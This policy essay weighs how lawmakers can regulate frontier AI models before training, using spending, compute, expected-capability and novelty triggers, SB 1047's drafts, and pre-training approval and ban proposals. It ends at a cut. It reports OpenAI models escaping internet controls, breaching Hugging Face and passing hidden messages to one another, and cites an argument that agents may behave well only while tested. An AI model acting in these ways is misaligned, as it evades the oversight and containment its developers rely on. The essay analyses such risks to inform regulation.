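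Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in general but think training compute is a poor one that is becoming harder to define. They ask, for example, whether a developer that restarts a failed run from an earlier checkpoint should count the repeated compute twice. This question is practical, since the K2 Team went back to an earlier checkpoint forty times. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what to count when a model keeps learning after release, or when a covered model invents the design of a smaller successor. Spending raises accounting questions too, such as whether to count a chip purchase all at once or over the years the chips are used, but accountants have long experience with them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the models, which makes it easier for legislators without technical training to keep the law up to date.

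They also argue that some risks come from the developer as a whole rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold. Or it might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge, which are more dangerous together than apart. They compare AI companies to banks, where one process failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

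A spending trigger also wouldn't discourage developers from investigating their models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn a trigger based on dangerous properties would. Larkfield's budget, for example, stays the same whatever its tests find.

Three months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had taken the opposite view in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on that draft. They wrote that the special challenges of frontier models come from the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably)", and so preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. A law can partly reconcile the two positions by using Larkfield's budget to decide whether to supervise Larkfield and then requiring it to test Heron, but the positions still conflict when a small company makes a dangerous model.

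Suppose a company called Pinecroft has thirty employees and spends $20 million a year. It downloads a strong general-purpose model and fine-tunes it on virology until it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Pinecroft's spending is 2% of what the sample clause requires, so the clause doesn't apply before training or even after a test has revealed what the model can do. A general compute threshold would probably miss Pinecroft too if it counted only the company's own training. The revoked Executive Order 14110 had a second threshold for such cases. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), this threshold covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, 10²³ FLOP costs about $70,000. But even this threshold would miss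 Pinecroft if the company trained on scientific papers and not on genetic sequences.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that company-based rules may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no "very good answer" for regulating whatever those rules don't cover. They still think company-based rules would be necessary, because the leading companies would pose risks of their own, and they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. This seems right but incomplete. High spending is a good reason to supervise a company, but a spending trigger also needs at least one rule beside it that applies to developers of any size, because low spending is a poor reason to exempt a developer from everything. One such rule could require developers to secure a model once they learn that it has a specified capability.

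Deliberate evasion looks easier to deal with. Larkfield could split itself into three companies that each spend $400 million, but banking and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a regulator would probably notice such a split. They also consider mixed triggers, such as covering every developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, combines a compute threshold with a revenue test.

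### SB 1047 and what a developer should expect

A lawmaker can also base a duty on what a developer should expect its model to be able to do. California's SB 1047 did this in two ways before its drafters dropped both. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 and others that "could reasonably be expected" to perform similarly on common benchmarks. Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later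 modifications. Hazardous capabilities included the ability to enable mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

The bill offered a way to do this without testing the model. The developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than an existing model that was clearly harmless or already had a positive determination. Larkfield could forecast Heron's scores from small experimental models and compare them with the existing model's scores. Errors in the forecast wouldn't matter much if Heron's predicted scores were well below those of the existing model. Larkfield would then certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the bill's other duties. If it couldn't make the determination, it would have to take a series of precautions, and it couldn't start training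 while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

In this design, a forecast that a model would lack hazardous capabilities mainly served to remove duties. A developer with no idea whether its model would be hazardous still knew that the duties applied, because its compute had already brought it under the bill and it had no grounds for an exemption. The argument that capabilities are unknowable before training is therefore a weak objection to the determination itself. It is a stronger objection to the ban on starting a risky run, which required developers to judge how much danger remained.

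The bill was harsher on developers who made mistakes. A determination was unreasonable if it left out a foreseeable risk, and a risk counted as foreseeable if a comparable developer or certain official bodies had identified it by the time the model was released. On a literal reading, Larkfield could make a careful determination in January, train until April and lose its protection because a competitor discovered a new risk in May, before the model's release.

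Later drafts softened this requirement. In April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the determination optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". By 5 June, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required only "reasonable assurance" that a model would lack hazardous capabilities, which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. A developer that had wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith also counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had taken the precautions. This is a sensible way to handle unwitting breaches, because the developer pays no fine for a capability it could not foresee, but it could not undo a theft that happened while Larkfield trained Heron without the required security.

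### The May 2024 definition

In May, the state Senate passed a version with a more precise test of expected performance. According to LawAI's article, it covered every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024.

The second part was meant to keep the bill from going out of date. It would probably have covered Heron, whose compute is far below the main threshold but well above it once adjusted for two years of better training methods.

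Larkfield could reach that conclusion fairly confidently, but a developer planning to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could not, because the line would be at about 2.8 × 10²⁴ if efficiency improved sixfold each year. The developer would have to compare a model it hadn't trained with one that perhaps nobody had trained in 2024. A regulator could help by publishing the equivalent amount of compute each year. But LawAI's article warns that under a similar federal law, companies might challenge such a figure in court unless the law explicitly authorised the regulator to set it. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

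MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics feared the test would gradually cover smaller and smaller models. That was its effect, and partly its purpose. thezvi, who supported the bill, replied in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the exemption already excluded harmless models, because their developers only had to point out that better models had proved harmless. This works while last year's best models are safe. Once ordinary frontier models can turn software flaws into working attacks, as several could in 2026, a developer has fewer harmless models to compare its own with, and the exemption becomes less useful.

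### The catch-22

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could qualify for the exemption only by testing a model, but could not train a model to test until they had qualified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis from June, quotes the Chamber's complaint that this put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models at all. The committee agreed that asking for an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing, and proposed removing the exemption.

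Nobody can test an untrained model, as the Chamber said, but the bill did not require developers to do so. A developer could train without the exemption if it took the precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. It could also claim the exemption without a test by showing that its model would be weaker than a harmless one, as the forum post *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) says that opponents also misdescribed the level of confidence the bill required and the meaning of its perjury clause.

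The committee's better reason for dropping the exemption was that the bill treated models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely on the word of their developers. This argument is persuasive if the remaining duties are cheap, as the committee insisted they were. It would be less persuasive for a duty like building the $30 million facility, because an exemption could save a harmless project a lot of money.

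### The final bill and the veto

By June the drafters had replaced the test of expected performance with a cost test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP if that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. It also covered some very large fine-tuning runs. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but not the $100 million threshold.

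LawAI points out in its article that this reversed how the definition's coverage would change over time. The May version covered models that passed either of two tests, so it reached more models as methods improved. The final version required models to pass both a compute test and a cost test, so it reached fewer as prices fell. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million already bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If prices halve every 2.1 years, it would buy twice as much by late 2026. Heron would fall far short of both tests. In return, developers got a definition they could apply with simple calculations.

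Before beginning to train a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and any copies it controlled;
- adopt a written safety and security protocol, with a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown;
- make senior staff responsible for following the protocol, and review it every year;
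- publish a redacted protocol, send a copy to the state's Attorney General, and keep the full text available to that office;
- take reasonable care to adopt other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

After the drafters' changes, Larkfield wouldn't need to forecast Heron's capabilities to know whether these duties applied, but it would need to do so to carry some of them out. The protections against theft, for instance, had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". The drafters had also replaced the ban on starting a risky training run with a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

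In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he said smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, while imposing strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

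Newsom's point about small models is a fair criticism of the final definition, but the drafters adopted that definition partly to reassure people who feared that the earlier one would cover too many small models. The earlier version, from May, would have covered more of them, though it was based on general performance and might still have missed a specialised model like Pinecroft's. Newsom's preference for actual risks is also hard to apply before training, when Larkfield doesn't know whether a hospital will use Heron to choose treatments or a shop will use it to write advertisements. A rule about the setting where a model is used can protect the hospital's patients, but it can't specify how Larkfield should guard the parameters during training.

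### The comparison with pathogen research

US policy on dangerous biological research has used a similar standard since 2012. The test in a 2024 federal policy was whether an experiment with certain pathogens was "reasonably anticipated" to have outcomes such as making them spread more easily or cause worse disease. An outcome met this test if people with the relevant scientific expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they weren't confident. Outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely didn't count. SB 1047 didn't explain "reasonably be expected" as clearly.

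The same policy also covered research that *did* result in such an outcome, whether or not anyone had anticipated it, so researchers who got a dangerous surprise came under the policy at that point but had not already broken it. Regulators can also agree on the response in advance. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) allowed EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, to continue a project on hybrid bat coronaviruses on the condition that the researchers stop experiments with any hybrid that grew more than ten times as well as the strain it came from, and report the result. But in 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than expected, while EcoHealth said that it had reported the data in 2018. A rule for surprises evidently needs to define exactly which results it covers.

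The 2024 policy took effect in May 2025, but that same week President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, a deadline they missed. His order also suspended federally funded research that met its definition of dangerous gain-of-function work. The definition covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that "seek[s] or achieve[s]" certain outcomes, so it depends less than the 2024 policy on what experts anticipate. The 2024 wording is therefore more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to current US rules.

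The comparison with AI is helpful but fails in several places. A virologist usually proposes a particular change to a particular virus, and a reviewer can look up what similar changes did. Pretraining changes every parameter of a model at once and affects thousands of skills, most of them unrelated to danger. The government could also enforce the federal policy by withholding research grants, which would matter little to a company that trains models with private money.

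The "non-trivial likelihood" standard separates biology experiments from one another much better than it separates frontier models. Experts expect most laboratory experiments not to make a virus more dangerous, so the standard picks out a small group that needs attention. In late 2026, experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of hacking skill in almost any frontier model trained extensively on code. For that capability, the standard would cover nearly the same models as a rule that applied to all frontier models, but it would also require a committee meeting. It might be more selective for rarer capabilities, but forecasters have less experience with those.

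An expected-capability trigger works worst for the first model with a new dangerous capability. Because nobody expects the capability, the duty doesn't apply when it would be most valuable. A clause covering unexpected capabilities can impose duties once a test reveals one, but it can't provide the protection that was missing before the test.

### Models that nobody understands yet

A lawmaker could instead regulate new models because nobody knows what they can do. LawAI's article calls this an "epistemic" element in a definition. The definition would cover poorly understood models, which may pose unfamiliar risks, and stop covering them once regulators were familiar with their capabilities and dangers. Like the May version of SB 1047, it could keep up with progress without a legislature revising a numerical threshold each year.

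Its model is the US law on new chemical substances, the Toxic Substances Control Act. The act requires notice and review, though LawAI's article describes the requirement as a licence. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts to manufacture a substance that isn't on the agency's list. The agency must then review the substance and reach a decision. If it finds that the substance is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If it lacks the information to judge, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits manufacture as far as necessary to protect people and the environment. Before Congress amended the law in 2016, a company could start manufacture once the review period ended unless the agency had acted.

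The choice between the old and new rules would make an enormous difference for AI, because a regulator would nearly always have too little information before training. Under the old rules, Larkfield could usually start training after 90 days, because the regulator's silence would count as permission. The new rules require restrictions when information is lacking, so the regulator would have to limit most frontier runs until it received evidence that only the runs themselves could produce. That would be much closer to a catch-22 than anything in SB 1047.

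Chemical companies avoid this problem because the law lets them make small quantities for research without giving notice. They can make a few grams, test them and send in the results before building a factory. Larkfield can't do the same with Heron, because its small experimental models are different models and may lack the capability that worries the regulator. The chemical procedure applies after a substance exists but before it is manufactured for sale, a stage closer to the release of an AI model than to the start of its training.

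Anyone can also look up a chemical's structure on the list, whereas two training runs with nearly the same design and data can produce models with different skills. LawAI's article suggests either using a proxy for unknown capabilities or authorising a regulator to classify models by a fixed process. For example, a regulator could list the models it has studied and treat a planned model as new if it would use three times the compute of any listed model, or a training method that none of them used. Larkfield could easily check the first condition, but it might need to ask the regulator about the second, since other companies keep their methods secret.

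The worst failure of a novelty trigger is to treat something dangerous as safe because it is familiar, so known dangers need a separate rule. When the Environmental Protection Agency first compiled its list of chemicals in the 1970s, it included about 62,000 substances already in commerce, among them asbestos, without a safety review. Similarly, after a year of cyberattacks using the same AI model, regulators might understand its capabilities perfectly, and a rule limited to unfamiliar models would no longer cover it.

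Further training can also make a well-understood model unfamiliar again. The chemicals law lets the agency demand a new notice when a company plans a significant new use for a substance already on the list. An AI law could do the same when a developer plans a large amount of new reinforcement learning for a well-understood model. Developers would know about such plans in advance, and the rule would cover changes like the one from GPT-4o to o1, which a compute threshold could easily miss.

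## Requirements that apply before training

A lawmaker can use triggers such as planned compute and research spending to place duties on Larkfield before Heron exists. Whether a duty is worth imposing that early depends on how burdensome it is and how much the lawmaker needs to know about Heron to justify it.

### Early duties in order of burden

Notice is the lightest duty, taking only a few hours of staff time. Larkfield tells a regulator that it plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and when the run will start and finish. This information is useful whatever Heron's capabilities turn out to be. The regulator can book evaluators for the right month, and it has a better chance of spotting a large run that nobody reported. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments learnt of new frontier models only when developers announced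 them or volunteered the information. The EU now requires notice of this kind.

A written plan for testing and stopping names the tests, the results that would halt the training run and the person who can halt it. SB 1047 would have required such a plan, which might take senior staff a few weeks to write. A developer needs one because it can't be sure before training that its model will be harmless. But a plan is almost as easy to ignore as to write, so this requirement does little unless another one makes the developer follow the plan once training starts.

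A capability forecast costs more, because Larkfield has to train and test small experimental models, though it would do much of that anyway. Belfield suggests that developers might have to submit a structured argument that a planned run is acceptably safe, with evidence of expected capabilities, details of security and plans for testing. Operators of nuclear plants file similar "safety cases", but Larkfield would have weaker evidence, because it has only trends in test scores where a reactor designer can calculate a good deal from known physics. A lawmaker can require a forecast without knowing what it will show. But if a regulator treated the forecast as an assurance about a skill that no existing model has, it would be worse off than with no forecast.

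Securing Heron's parameters (often called its weights) is much more expensive. Belfield cites a scale from the research organisation RAND with five levels of security. The third would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth is meant to stop the most capable states. In September 2024 he wrote that no company had reached the third. A substantial chance that Heron will be dangerous in the wrong hands is enough to justify requiring this protection, which has to be ready before there is anything to steal. Larkfield would pay for some security anyway to protect its investment, so the law mainly has to require whatever further security the public needs. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds security during training the least controversial of the current proposals, although he is wary of new regulation and puts a low probability on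 an AI catastrophe. Requiring the highest level of security for every run above 10²⁵ FLOP would be far more controversial, so estimates of capability still matter when a lawmaker decides how much security to require.

Prior approval means Larkfield can't start training until a regulator agrees. The regulator doesn't need to know Heron's capabilities if it checks only that the facility is secure and that a plan exists. But if it has to decide whether Heron will be safe, it faces the same uncertainty as Larkfield and has less information.

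Prohibition is the strictest requirement and needs the most justification. A lawmaker might be confident that a certain kind of training run would produce a dangerous system, or might think that even a small chance of this is intolerable. The second view doesn't require knowing the system's capabilities, but it does require rough estimates of the probability and severity of harm. People who disagree about prohibition mostly disagree about those two estimates.

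### Harm before the final tests

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that lawmakers can't safely wait for the final tests before a model's release. Thieves may copy a dangerous model, or employees may leak it, while it is still inside the company, even if nobody intends to release it. The article's example is Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked in 2023. This is a rather weak example, because Meta had already shared the model with outside researchers. The argument still holds, though, because thieves can copy an unfinished checkpoint and do the post-training themselves.

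Internal use of a model can cause harm too. Larkfield's engineers might let Heron write code for the company's own systems months before release, and Heron might introduce flaws that nobody notices. A model can also act outside the task it was given, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced the safeguards for them. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

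Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) first reported that the models involved in the breach included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), says the main cause was an internal research model that the company never intended to release. A law that required tests before release would therefore never have applied to that model.

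Some of the behaviour also began before the July tests, in May, when models started leaving unauthorised messages for one another during reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed some of the messages later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant they were. OpenAI later locked away the main model's parameters and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs.

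All this is good evidence for isolating the training systems before a run starts and for deciding beforehand who must react to warning signs. A duty that began with the July tests would have come too late for the events in May. The incident is weaker evidence for forecasts or prior approval. OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking because it already knew they were good at it, so it would probably have learned little from a forecast. Isolation is hard to get right, even for a developer that has had a warning. Lorica reports that in September another internal model at OpenAI used a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet.

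Most American bills place the decisive check after training. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, as Reason (2025) reported. The bill's text, reproduced by congress.wiki, defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. By that definition, OpenAI's research model would not have needed approval. A bipartisan bill that cites the Hugging Face incident would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The department could shut down a model in internal use only if it found out about the model, and it could not prevent harm that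 happened before the shutdown.

### Why stopping gets harder

People who favour requirements before training often add that developers find it harder to stop once they have spent money on training. Part of the reason is psychological. In a 1985 experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, people who had paid full price for a theatre season ticket went to more plays in the first half of the season than people who had received a discount, although both groups had already spent their money.

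But sunk costs matter even to a developer that reasons perfectly. Suppose that Heron will cost $80 million, that Larkfield spends $60 million of this before the final tests, and that it expects $100 million in revenue. The tests reveal a risk that Larkfield expects to cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it had known this at the outset, it would have expected to lose $30 million and would have dropped the project. But with only $20 million left to spend, it expects to gain $30 million by going ahead, so it releases the model.

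This decision can be reasonable. Society can't recover the $60 million either, and a finished model that does more good than harm is worth releasing even if training it was a mistake. The danger comes from harm that Larkfield doesn't pay for. If Heron would cause $300 million of expected damage to other people and Larkfield expects to pay only $50 million of it, the public would want to stop the release, but Larkfield would have much more reason to resist than it had before training.

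If Larkfield writes a stopping rule before training and an outsider can enforce it, the rule addresses the problem of sunk costs with fairly little downside. Sunk costs are a weaker reason to refuse permission to train, because a refusal also stops every model that would have passed its tests.

### Choices that can't be undone

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what will go wrong. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads.

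Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct, so that mistakes do little damage. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. On this view, a stopping plan and good security are worth more effort than an elaborate forecast, because they let Larkfield change course whatever Heron turns out to be.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more precise reason for caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when development can't be undone and its costs will become clearer later. They showed that even someone who isn't averse to risk should develop less than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, because preserving the area keeps the choice open.

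Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case training it brings society $300 million, and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of $2 billion. Training it now has an expected value of 0.9 × $300 million − 0.1 × $2 billion, or $70 million, which looks acceptable. But if a delay costing $50 million would reveal whether the model will be dangerous, society could train it only if it will be harmless. The expected value would then be 0.9 × $300 million − $50 million, or $220 million. If the delay reveals nothing, it wastes $50 million.

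The case for a pause before training depends on whether waiting brings information. For a new capability, most of the information comes from training the model. Myrick Freeman pointed out in 1984 that when people can learn only by developing, the value of information may favour development. Researchers could still learn something during a pause if they used it to study existing models or build better defences, but waiting alone wouldn't reveal what the new model can do.

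Training can also be reversed, unlike flooding a valley, because Larkfield can delete Heron as long as nobody else has a copy. The irreversible events are theft, escape and publication. Arrow and Fisher's argument is therefore a strong reason to secure the parameters, which keeps the decision to train reversible, but a weaker reason to forbid training.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that Heron will have a dangerous capability. If it does, it will cause $5 billion of harm before later tests could detect the capability, and an early precaution would prevent half of that harm. The expected benefit of the precaution is

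0.02 × $5 billion × 0.5 = $50 million

A security measure that costs $10 million is clearly worthwhile. A delay that costs $200 million isn't, even if it would prevent just as much harm. A higher probability reverses the verdict on the delay:

| Chance of the capability | Expected benefit | Security measure ($10 million) | Delay ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $5 million | Not worth it | Not worth it |
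| 2% | $50 million | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 8% | $200 million | Worth it | Breaks even |
| 10% | $250 million | Worth it | Worth it |

The security measure breaks even at a probability of 0.4%, so a lawmaker can overestimate it by a factor of five and still be right to require the measure. This is the main reason cheap duties are much easier to justify than expensive ones when the probability is uncertain.

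The table shows the effect of each precaution used alone. If Larkfield has already paid for the security measure, the delay can reduce only the remaining half of the harm. If it would prevent half of that remainder, its break-even point rises from 8% to 16%, and a delay that looked worthwhile at 10% no longer is. Anyone arguing for a delay should therefore compare it with a world where developers already take the cheap precautions.

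The result also depends on two other assumptions. The calculation treats harm as certain once the capability exists, but thieves may never try to steal Heron. If only one dangerous model in ten led to harm, the expected benefit would fall to $5 million, and even the security measure would not be worth its cost. The calculation also leaves out the worst cases. A further 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, half of it preventable, would add $500 million to the expected benefit and justify the delay. Nobody can measure a probability of 0.1% for an event that has never happened, even with data on existing models. Supporters of a pause tend to think that such cases dominate the calculation, while opponents reply that numbers like these could justify stopping almost anything.

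### Why not leave it to liability

We might expect Larkfield to buy a $10 million measure that prevents $50 million of expected harm if the courts would make it pay for the damage. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine how well liability works. It works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and it saves administrative costs because courts act only after harm has occurred. It works poorly when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

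Larkfield's inability to pay is enough to change the result. If its assets are worth $600 million, it can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only 0.02 × $600 million × 0.5, or $6 million, and it won't spend $10 million on it. Victims may also find it hard to prove that a stolen copy of Heron was behind an attack. Both points favour regulation. Larkfield's better knowledge favours liability, but less so before training, when even Larkfield knows little. Shavell thought liability and regulation often work best together, and a required minimum of security backed by liability for harm would fit his analysis well.

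Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast society should adopt a risky new technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, society learns over time whether the technology might cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it may be unable to switch back afterwards. Society should usually start slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster. If potential damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt it too fast.

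Their model concerns how AI is used across the economy, so it supports gradual release and limits on internal use more directly than limits on training. It is relevant to training only to the extent that a trained model is likely to be used, which is usually the case after an expensive run because the developer needs to recover its money.

### Approval before training

The fullest plan for approval is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for new types of aircraft. A developer that intends to exceed a large compute threshold would apply for permission to train. Its application would describe the model, give a timetable and estimate how capabilities will develop, and the regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. While the model trained under supervision, the regulator would set the requirements for its release, and the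 developer would design an experiment for each one. The experiments would take place after training.

This order fits the argument that a model's capabilities are unknown before training. Compute triggers the requirements. The regulator checks security before training, when the developer can already demonstrate it, and leaves the harder decision about whether the model is safe to release until the model exists. The capability estimates are the least reliable part of the application. They are useful for planning tests but are a poor basis for refusing permission.

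*Certified Safe* also draws on the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that it had checked for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before sale. That was early enough because the medicine harmed nobody while in the laboratory. The Hugging Face incident shows that a check before sale can be too late for AI. But a regulator can't simply move the same check to before training, because there is not yet any evidence about the model comparable to the results of a drug trial.

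Belfield compares approval for a training run to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A launch authority can estimate where debris would fall, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a capability that has never appeared. He would start by requiring notice and move towards approval only as systems became more capable and the risks rose. Governments could enforce the rules by denying advanced chips to companies that don't comply, which is an unusually strong sanction. He says his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms made compute less important, and Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that this may be happening.

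### Agents that nobody can test safely

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, April 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argue for prohibiting sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Long-term planning agents are systems that choose plans by how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent might gain by preventing people from interfering with its goal.

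They argue that tests can't rule this out. An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave well until the test ends, so the result is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. If the test is realistic enough to fool the agent, it may give the agent a real opportunity to do harm. They therefore propose that regulators list the dangerous capabilities, estimate the resources needed to build a long-term planning agent that has them, and forbid developers to build long-term planning agents with more resources than that.

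This kind of ban largely avoids the notice problem. Larkfield knows how it intends to train Heron and with what resources, so it can tell whether the ban applies without knowing what Heron will be able to do. The regulator has to make that difficult estimate instead, and will sometimes get it wrong.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports Cohen and colleagues, because the damage happened during a test of dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI learnt a great deal from the test, and stricter isolation might have prevented the damage. The incident shows that a badly isolated test can be dangerous. A safe and useful test may still be possible, though perhaps not for more capable agents.

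A more practical difficulty is that developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train frontier models for long tasks. The ban might cover most of the leading companies' new models if "long-term" means several hours, and perhaps none if it means several years. The proposal could seem like a narrow exception in 2024, but a lawmaker in late 2026 would have to choose the time horizon very carefully.

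### The Ban Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House). It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and an approval system, and the argument about unknown capabilities affects each differently.

The ban depends on a system's capabilities. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text forbids anyone to build or deploy a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Before training, Larkfield might reasonably be confident that Heron won't fit either description, but it can't be certain. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar),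 has a wider definition. It covers systems that "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might already cover a model like OpenAI's Astra. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

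The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes systems with these characteristics as banned, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. If they are banned, the bill reaches well beyond superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A ban this broad would reduce the notice problem, because if almost every frontier model has a forbidden trait, Larkfield can be fairly sure that Heron will have one too.

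The pause depends on compute, so developers can easily tell whether it applies. According to Stan, it would begin immediately for systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause would delay Heron, but Larkfield could avoid it by slightly trimming the training data, just as it could avoid the European threshold.

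After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department therefore wouldn't have to determine at the planning stage what it could only learn from the finished model. Much would depend on what it required in a plan. Larkfield could supply security and testing arrangements, but it couldn't prove that Heron would never become superintelligent.

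Cappelletti (2026) reports that Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. These penalties are easiest to justify for someone who sets out to build a forbidden system or trains a model in secret during the pause. They would be very hard to justify for a developer whose model had capabilities no one expected, because fair notice matters most in criminal law.

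Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won a majority in the November elections, and *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill is gaining support, though it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will back it. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto it.

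### Cost, discretion and entrenchment

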